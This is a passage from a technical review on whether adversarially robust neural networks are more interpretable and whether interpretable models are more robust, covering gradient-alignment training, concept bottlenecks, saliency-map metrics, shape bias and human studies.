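Even if robust networks do have simpler representations, their computations might not be easier to trace. Elimadi tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies of the model further, each on a billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. Since words can't change by small amounts, the attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model.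 It raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the adversarially trained copy's by 0.36.

Both copies still finished sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. The robust copy had 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features active at the relevant words (1,196 compared with 1,612), and a matched autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error.

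The test of traceability was the size of the circuit, the set of internal connections that carries out the task. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance and kept the top ones as they were. The rest received the values they would have had for a prompt with the two names swapped. If $Y$ is the amount by which the model favours the right name over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

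$$\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{swapped})}.$$

| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy was much easier to trace than the standard copy when the explanation had to be nearly complete. At that level, the standard copy's "circuit" took up about half the model. The robust copy was no easier to trace when a rough account of the behaviour was enough, despite its simpler representation. The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tried only a limited set of circuit sizes, but the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other three adversarially trained copies that passed the robustness checks, and with a second collection of training text. The result comes from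 a single task in one small language model, and nobody has shown that image classifiers behave the same way.

### Are standard networks as tangled as the hypothesis assumes?

The superposition hypothesis drew partly on early work on image classifiers, which described neurons as mixed and hard to interpret. Several researchers questioned that description in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier that early interpretability research relied on. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models, where he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function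 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. Owen Lewis, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition and adversarial examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the same name, "John", for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel.

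A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so a large model may be hard to follow even if its neurons are readable.

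If most neurons do have one job, superposition becomes a weaker explanation of why standard networks are hard to read, and robust training has less superposition to reduce. Features could still interfere, because a neuron with a single job can affect later layers in ways that overlap with the effects of many other neurons. Some overlap is also unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

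InceptionV1 allows a direct test in image classifiers because its neurons became readable without adversarial training. If the improved versions are just as easy to fool as the original, mixed neurons can't be the main cause of adversarial examples. If they are clearly harder to fool at the same clean accuracy, that would support the interference hypothesis, which still lacks evidence from a real network that changing how neurons mix features improves robustness.

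## Whether interpretable models are robust in turn

Most of the experiments so far made a network robust and then examined how well people could understand it. Some researchers have instead trained a network to be interpretable and then attacked it to see whether interpretability brings robustness.

Such a test can mislead in two ways. The training method may make the model robust through something other than interpretability, for example by making the output change more slowly. The attack may also be too weak. PGD follows the input gradient, so a method that alters the gradient may only make the decision boundary harder to find, without moving it. The best safeguard is an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence.

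A weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is, as happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked distilled networks with a single gradient step. On two of their three datasets, the attack usually left the images unchanged because the gradients were too small for the computer to represent. But perturbations made for other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as easily as undefended ones.

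### Penalising large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez's own method adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_xL(x,y)\|_2^2.$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and attacked them with single-step perturbations made for other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to the perturbation size used in training, and the gradient penalty was generally better at larger sizes. They report the accuracies only as curves. Their adversarial training used single-step attacks, and they did not run PGD or an adaptive attack. They found that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable" when the attack used those networks' own gradients. Their evidence therefore supports little beyond resistance to attacks made for other networks.

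They also asked 11 people to label digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a wrong label chosen by the attacker. For the penalised network, people picked the attacker's label as the most plausible for 16.4% of the images, compared with 2.0% for a standard network, so its mistakes were easier to understand, at least in this small sample.

The penalty favors small gradients, not readable ones, so these results don't show that readable gradients cause robustness. Adversarial training is also roughly a gradient penalty, so readability and robustness may both result from the same smoothing.

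### Training the gradient towards a picture

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave the gradient a direction to match. If $f_y(x)$ is the score of the correct class and $I(x)$ is a saliency map to imitate, their loss is

$$L(x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_xf_y(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|\nabla_xf_y(x)\|_2.$$

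The best maps came from an adversarially trained network, with its gradients averaged over 50 noisy copies of each image and the weakest values set to zero. The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 40-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, they also tried other maps as targets:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps from a robust network, averaged over noisy copies | 85.7% | 14.3% |
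| Maps from a robust network, plain gradients | 85.4% | 8.2% |
| Averaged maps from a robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Maps from a standard network, averaged over noisy copies | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| No maps, penalty on the gradients of all class scores | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ budget 80/255 | 90.3% | 25.4% |

When the maps came from a more robust network and the penalty was stronger, accuracy under attack rose to 18.8%, compared with 38.4% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the maps.

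Shuffling the map's pixels, which keeps every value but destroys the picture, removed most of the benefit. Smaller gradients can't explain this, because on the digits, shuffling more pixels made the gradients smaller and the network less robust.

The maps from a standard network are harder to reconcile with the idea that readability helps. Their averaged versions can also be fairly readable, and Noack and colleagues point to one that shows a bird's head and neck, yet training on them gave only 1.8%. The network may have become robust mainly by copying a robust teacher. The researchers reply that averaged maps worked better than plain gradients from the same teacher, so the method does more than copy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other maps, because the researchers tuned the weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ for a robust network's plain gradients and reused them everywhere else.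 They didn't try an adaptive attack.

### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust teacher. Their loss has a term for each of the $C$ classes:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xf_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is a direction in which the image $x$ should change to look more like class $t$. In the simplest versions, it points from $x$ to a fixed image $r_t$, so $g(x,t)=r_t-x$. That image can be the average of all training images in class $t$, or one chosen arbitrarily from them.

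The most elaborate version uses a diffusion model, which learns the direction that makes a noisy image $\tilde x$ more probable. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla\log p(t\mid\tilde x)=\nabla\log p(\tilde x\mid t)-\nabla\log p(\tilde x),$$

so subtracting the direction for images in general from the direction for images of class $t$ leaves the part that concerns the class. The classifier trains only on clean images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

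| Training method | Clean | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the diffusion model's directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

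This is the best evidence that aligned gradients make a network more robust. AutoAttack isn't adaptive in the strict sense, but one of its four attacks doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients more aligned and the network more robust. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion version reached 43.5% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. When Ganz and colleagues added the alignment term to TRADES, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 45.8%.

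However, the targets encourage smoothness as well as readable gradients. The score $f_t(x)=-\tfrac12\|x-r_t\|^2$ has exactly the gradient $r_t-x$, so a classifier that picks the nearest $r_t$ would satisfy the alignment term perfectly. This classifier is very smooth, because its gradient changes only as fast as the image does. An arbitrary training image worked about as well as the class average, although a single image is not a natural target for every input. Much of the gain from these two targets may therefore come from smoothness. The diffusion targets have a similar bias, because they describe the ideal classifier of noisy images, and randomized smoothing gets its robustness from classifying noisy images.

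### Keeping explanations stable

Another line of work asks for explanations that stay the same under attack. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. The contributions in the map $I(x,c)$ add up to the score $f_c(x)$. Suppose an attack changes $x$ to $x'$ and the label from $y$ to $t$. The researchers proved that the two maps must then change by a minimum amount:

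$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,t)-I(x',t)\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big).$$

If "dog" scores 5 and "cat" scores 1, a successful attack has to close a gap of 4. Each class's map adds up to its score, so the map must change by at least as much as the score does. The two maps together therefore change by at least 4, or 2 on average.

The training loss adds $\gamma$ times the largest change in the maps that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Nobody knows the attacker's label in advance, so the loss includes the maps of all the wrong classes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. A second version measures the change under an ordinary attack on the classification loss.

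Under 200-step PGD at 8/255, the two versions correctly classified 27.0% and 29.0% of 200 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. With so few images, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The baseline is also weak, since adversarial training had already reached about 46% on this dataset in 2017. The researchers confirmed that accuracy fell as the attack's budget and number of steps grew, which is evidence against gradient masking, but they didn't design an adaptive attack.

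The method also shows less about interpretability than its name suggests. It closely resembles TRADES, because it trains on perturbed images and stabilising a map also stabilises the score that the map sums to. No part of the loss rewards a map that makes sense to a person. When Boopathy and colleagues stabilised only the map of the correct class, accuracy fell to 6.5%. This fits the view that protecting the gap between the scores matters more than a stable explanation.

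### Readable gradients with little robustness

Readable gradients do not guarantee robustness. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found fragile networks that have them. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and attacked each with ten-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
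|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients looked well aligned even with a training budget of 1/255. A very large attack on these networks often produced a picture of another class, such as a dog in place of a cat, as it does with highly robust networks. Yet the network trained at 1/255 was almost defenceless against attacks of 8/255, though it kept a third of its accuracy at 4/255 and so was less fragile than a standard network. We can therefore infer from a readable gradient that a network has probably had some smoothing, but not what budget it withstands. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye, so the alignment may still have improved with the budget without their noticing.

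Ganz and colleagues' experiments with vision transformers support the same conclusion. Training these networks towards class averages or single images made their gradients visibly more meaningful, but accuracy at 8/255 stayed at about 0.2%. Accuracy reached 22.1% with the diffusion targets.

A small training budget did improve another kind of robustness, accuracy on a new dataset. Networks trained on house numbers were tested on handwritten digits. The standard network got 54.0% right, the one trained at 1/255 got 76.0%, and the one trained at 8/255 got 69.3%. Adding random noise to the training images worked almost as well, at up to 74.7%.

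### Features with a single meaning

If superposition causes adversarial examples, a network whose units are monosemantic, meaning that each represents one concept, should be harder to attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary features with more monosemantic ones, but mostly tested them against noise.

They started with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture and different ones to different pictures. To make the features more specific, they either kept all outputs non-negative during training or added a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, using 100 ImageNet classes.

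| Test | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Strong Gaussian noise on test images | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Sketches instead of photographs | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% |

The largest gain by far is in robustness to wrong training labels, but a classifier that copes with those can still fail on adversarial examples. The gains on noisy and unfamiliar images are small, and the main experiments include no adversarial attack.

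The features were also far from having one meaning each. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues took the images that activated it and measured the share belonging to the most common class among them. This share rose from 1.0%, about chance with 100 classes, to 12.3% with non-negative training. The measure gives low scores to some good features, since a unit that detects wheels would respond to many kinds of vehicle.

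Their theory doesn't extend to adversarial attacks either. In a task with two inputs, where the label indicates which is larger, they compare a single-meaning feature $x_1$ with a mixed feature $x_1-x_2$. If at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, $x_1$ separates the two classes better by their measure. But the mixed feature is more robust to attack, because it contains all the information the task needs. Apart from ties, its sign always gives the correct answer, and an attacker can change the sign only by changing which input is larger. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right about three-quarters of the time even without an attack.

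### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is interpretable by design. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then calculates its answer from that list alone, usually with a weighted sum. Anyone can see which concepts led to the answer.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested an interpretable model that rates the emotions in film music. It predicts seven qualities of a recording, including melodiousness and dissonance, and uses them to produce eight ratings, such as tension and tenderness. An iterative gradient attack increased its errors much less than those of an ordinary network, and about as little as those of adversarially trained networks. The result held over ten training runs. On clean recordings, the interpretable model's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true ratings,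 slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.73.

A control with the same narrow layer but no training on named concepts was as vulnerable as the ordinary network, so the shape of the network can't explain the difference. The amount of data might, because the concept labels came from a collection of 5,000 recordings, while the other models were trained on the 360 in the emotion dataset. Training an ordinary network to predict the same concepts as extra outputs, without having to base its answer on them, would show whether the difference comes from the extra data or from basing the answer on the concepts.

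The attack may also have been weaker than it looks. Its steps were twice as large as the perturbation budget, so every step pushed each input value to one end of its permitted range, never to a value in between. Adversarial training used attacked recordings only in every fifth pass through the data. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that one model and one task are too few for a general conclusion.

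An attacker can target the readable concept layer itself. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a model that identifies 15 bird species from 312 visual attributes. Because the model's last step is a weighted sum, one can easily calculate how far the attributes must change before the predicted species changes. The average distance was only 0.46, with each attribute ranging from 0 to 1. Such an attack also corrupts the explanation, so a person checking the model would see the wrong species along with attributes that seem to justify it.

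Sridhar reports that a new training penalty raises this distance to more than 4,200 while lowering accuracy by 2.2%. The true smallest change can't be that large, because two lists of 312 values between 0 and 1 are never more than $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$ apart. Replacing one bird's list with that of another species changes the answer, so the distance must be below 17.7 in any model that can tell the species apart. The calculations also concern changes to the concept values themselves. An attacker who can alter only the photograph has to change those values through the network that predicts them, and the calculations don't measure how well that network resists.

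### How far the implication holds

The case that interpretable models are robust is strongest for input gradients. Training a network so that its input gradients point in sensible directions makes it more resistant to small $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes, though usually less so than adversarial training does against the attack used in training. It is still unclear whether this resistance comes from the gradients being readable or from the smoothness that the training also produces. A control experiment could train the gradients towards targets that are equally smooth and equally useful for classification but look meaningless to people. If the resulting networks were just as robust, readability would be a by-product of the training and not the source of the robustness.

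Features with a single meaning have so far mainly helped classifiers learn better from bad labels. The evidence that concept bottlenecks resist attacks on the input comes from a small music experiment with unequal training data. None of these studies tested whether people could predict a model's answers from its explanations, so they don't show whether interpretability in that more demanding sense makes models more robust.

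## How the interpretability of robust models is tested

A saliency map can look clear without describing the model faithfully, and even a faithful map may not help the person who reads it. Most tests of robust models involve no people and compare the map with something a computer can measure, such as the position of the object in the photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines explanation utility as how much an explanation raises people's chance of correctly predicting what the model will do. Measuring it requires an experiment with people. If they can predict a model's answers 60% of the time without a map and 75% of the time with one, the map has a utility of 0.15.

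### Finding the object

The pointing game counts a map as correct if its strongest pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A stricter test, weakly supervised localisation, draws a second box around the map's strongest region. The map passes if the two boxes overlap on more than half of the area they cover together.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) used both tests in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* to compare nine kinds of saliency map on 12 ImageNet networks. Ten of the networks formed five pairs, each with a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The researchers chose 2,000 photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly, excluding any in which the object filled more than half of the picture. Without this size limit, a Gaussian blob that doesn't depend on the network passes the stricter test on about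 52% of ImageNet photographs.

The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50. GradCAM produces a coarse map by averaging the channels of a late layer, weighted by their influence on the class score. RISE and LIME hide parts of the image and record how the score changes.

| Map | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Box overlap, standard | Box overlap, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
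| Input gradient | 64.5% | 86.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.3% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| GradCAM | 92.0% | 92.0% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| RISE | 93.2% | 92.1% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| LIME | 81.1% | 78.8% | 45.5% | 47.0% |

Across the five architectures, adversarial training significantly improved the maps based on input gradients but not the other kinds. The gain for gradients was small in AlexNet, the oldest network, where pointing game accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.9%. Someone who only wants to locate the object has little reason to use a robust network, because GradCAM on the standard ResNet-50 finds the object more often than the input gradient of the robust ResNet-50. The standard network also has higher clean accuracy (76% compared with 56%).

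Both tests assume that a network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a network distinguished cats from dogs by the brightness of the room, a faithful map would highlight the room and fail the tests. A good score therefore shows that the map highlights what a person would, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the assumption holds.

The remaining two networks were ResNet-50s trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, a method called AdvProp. Averaged over the nine kinds of map, they located objects better than the standard ResNet-50 but less well than the adversarially trained one. Nourelahi and colleagues report that the AdvProp networks kept 69% and 74% accuracy under attack, compared with 36% for the adversarially trained network. If those figures are right, better localisation doesn't simply follow from greater robustness. But the attack took only seven steps,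 and such a large advantage needs confirming with a stronger attack.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness. For the deletion score, a program turns pixels grey, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's probability for the class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good, because the probability should fall quickly if the map ranks the important pixels highest. For the insertion score, the program starts from a grey image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

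Deletion and insertion scores both depend heavily on the network's initial confidence. Suppose two networks have identical maps, and in each the probability falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed. If one starts at 0.89 and the other at 0.56, the average confidences of the standard and robust ResNet-50, their deletion scores are 0.445 and 0.28. The robust network's map looks better because its deletion score is lower, even though the maps are the same. Its insertion score is worse for the same reason.

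Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust networks had better deletion scores and standard networks had better insertion scores, whatever kind of map was used. The correlation between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score was 0.88. They advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence. Dividing each score by the network's average confidence is a rough correction. For ResNet-50, the uncorrected deletion scores are 0.057 for the robust network and 0.108 for the standard one, and the insertion scores are 0.50 and 0.73. After the correction, the robust network is slightly better on both, with a deletion score of 0.10 against 0.12 and an insertion score of 0.89 against 0.82.

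Photographs with half their pixels greyed out are also unlike anything in the training set, so the predicted probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost the pixels that mattered.

### Retraining on the marked pixels

One remedy is to train new networks on the altered pictures, as Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the original network's input gradient. Then they trained one new network on images that kept only the top $k$% of the pixels, and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$%. Their score is the difference in test accuracy:

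$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A random ranking would score zero on average. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradients of standard ResNets scored below zero when $k$ was less than 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest. The gradients of adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero, and larger training budgets raised the score. The contrast was milder for simpler networks trained on house numbers. The standard network also scored above zero there, but the robust ones scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10$.

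DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the marked pixels, but the original network may have used different information. The positions of the pixels that are kept can also reveal the label. If a robust network's gradient traces the outline of a horse, the new network may recognise the outline regardless of the pixels' colours. Removing those pixels leaves a hole of the same shape, so the bottom pixels can reveal the label too, and the net effect on the score is hard to predict.

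Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern, one above the other in random order, and only the digit determines the label. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. The robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. The standard networks' gradients marked the pattern as well, unless the digit was in the top half of every training picture. These gradients mark places where the digit appears in other pictures, which the researchers call feature leakage.

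An example with ten-number inputs shows how a network's gradient can fail to identify which number carries the signal. In each input, one of the first five numbers equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify these inputs perfectly by adding up the first five numbers, but its gradient is then equally large at all five, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have gradients of this kind even when it separates the two classes by the largest possible margin.

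An attacker who can change each entry by up to 0.35 can move the sum by $5\times0.35=1.75$, which is enough to reverse its sign. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any entry of size 0.35 or less, because the entry with the signal still has a size of at least 0.65 after the attack and no other entry exceeds 0.35. On a clean input, the gradient of such a network is zero except at the entry with the signal. The adversarially trained networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment had gradients much like this.

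The standard network's gradient is correct in this example, since raising any of the five entries would change the sum. But it only describes the effect of a small change, and people who read a saliency map usually want to know which entry produced the answer.

### Sparsity and stability

Short explanations are easier to read, and an explanation that changes when the image barely does is hard to rely on. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both properties in standard and adversarially trained networks. For sparsity they used the Gini index,

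$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where $|\phi|_{(1)},\dots,|\phi|_{(d)}$ are the sizes of the map's $d$ entries from smallest to largest. A map whose entries all have the same size scores 0, and a large map with a single non-zero entry scores almost 1. Pure Gaussian noise scores about 0.41.

They measured stability in two ways, both with changes to the image that left the predicted class the same. Input-side stability is the structural similarity between the map of a clean image and the map of a copy with added noise. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores $z$:

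$$\text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

The division in the numerator is entry by entry, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A low value is good, because a high one means that the map changed a lot while the scores hardly changed.

Bhusal and colleagues' theory explains why adversarial training might not be enough to keep maps stable. For a single-layer model $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, the input gradient changes by at most

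$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The stability of the map thus depends on curvature, or how fast the slope of the output changes. Adversarial training directly limits changes in the output but not changes in its slope. To make the slope change more gradually, the researchers inserted a block after an early part of the network. The block blurs each channel of that part's output with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels using learned weights and adds the result to the original output.

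The table gives their results for plain input gradients, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clothing, ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
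| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as the theory of $\ell_\infty$ attacks predicts, and steadier when noise was added to the image. Smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training worsened output-side stability on all three datasets, and integrated gradients showed the same pattern. Smoothing reversed about two-thirds of this loss on clothing and four-fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The table has no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The adversarially trained ImageNette network classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attack, which makes it a weak example of a robust model.

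The type of filter mattered too. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter lowered ROS on clothing to 10.01, better than the standard network's score. But the same change raised ROS from 9.19 to 11.94 for integrated gradients on that dataset.

Part of the apparent trade-off may come from the formula for ROS. Suppose the same small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 20% and its scores by 2, and a robust network's map by 10% and its scores by 0.5. The robust map is twice as steady, but its ROS is worse, at 0.2 compared with 0.1. ROS also divides the change in each entry of the map by that entry's size, so an increase from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1, and sparse maps have many tiny entries. Both effects tend to raise the ROS of robust networks, which usually have steadier scores and sparser maps. To separate these effects from real instability,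 one could compare the change in the whole map, relative to its overall size, at matched changes in the scores.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness with ROAD, a deletion test that fills the gaps with noisy estimates instead of grey. Adversarial training improved the score for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.49. On clothing images, it made the gradient maps much sparser but hardly changed their score (0.22 to 0.21), so sparser maps are evidently not always more faithful.

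### What the units detect

Saliency maps concern whole predictions, while *Network Dissection* examines single units by comparing them with labelled image regions. Each unit gets the label that fits it best out of about 1,400, which range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used this method in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* to compare three standard ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures.

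Robust networks had more units for simple patterns and fewer for objects. The robust GoogLeNet had twice as many colour detectors as the standard one and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than the standard one, and its units responded to fewer different concepts on average (22.4 compared with 26.1). Whether this makes a robust network more interpretable depends on what one wants from a unit. Its units are simpler and more consistent, but fewer of them detect the muzzles and ears that a person would mention in explaining why a picture shows a dog.

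A ResNet-50 trained on images with randomly altered textures, without any adversarial examples, also gained colour and texture detectors and lost object and part detectors. The shift therefore isn't specific to adversarial training.

A single label can leave out much of what a unit does. Chen and colleagues switched off units one at a time and counted how many predictions changed on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled", a texture, responded to car wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 predictions that had matched the shape and 22 that had matched the texture. In the robust AlexNet, the texture units mattered about equally for both kinds of prediction.

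### Shape and texture

The same mixed pictures show whether a whole network classifies more by shape or by texture. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, the answer "cat" counts for shape and "elephant" for texture. Chen and colleagues excluded answers that matched neither, which each network gave for at least a quarter of the 1,200 pictures. Of the remaining answers, about 25% matched the shape for the three standard networks and about 67% for the robust ones.

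Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, repainted some photographs in the style of random paintings, which destroys most of the texture, and shuffled square patches of others, which destroys the shape. Robust networks did better than standard ones on repainted photographs and, in most tests, worse on shuffled ones. Because robust networks have lower clean accuracy, Zhang and Zhu also tested a control, a standard network whose training they stopped early so that its clean accuracy was similarly low. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, the networks correctly classified the following shares of repainted photographs, counting only those whose originals they had also classified correctly.

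| Training | Repainted photographs | Accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard, stopped early | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 18.3% | 0.2% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Single-step attacks, budget 8/255 | 15.1% | 0.0% |

The control did no better than the fully trained standard network, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The network trained at 1/255 improved almost as much as the one trained at 8/255, although it had almost no resistance to attacks at 8/255. A little robustness is apparently enough, as Aggarwal and colleagues found for readable gradients. On Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs, the gains were much smaller, from 16.8% to at most 22.5%.

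Saying that robust networks prefer shape may also overstate what they have learned. When Zhang and Zhu kept only the coarse detail of the Caltech photographs, a robust network still got 71.1% of them right, compared with 15.8% for the standard one. With only the fine detail, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%. Texture is mostly fine detail, so a network that has only learned to ignore fine detail would also appear to prefer shape. Chen and colleagues' silhouettes are a stricter test because they contain only an outline. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 4.0% to 22.3%, a large gain that still left most silhouettes unrecognised.

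The type of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu trained networks against slight bending of the image instead of changes to pixel values. These networks were about as vulnerable to PGD as standard networks, and their saliency maps looked different from those of PGD-trained networks.

### Tests with people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly tested whether people can predict what a unit responds to. They compared nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, and chose 84 units at random from each. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and at least 63 took part for each network.

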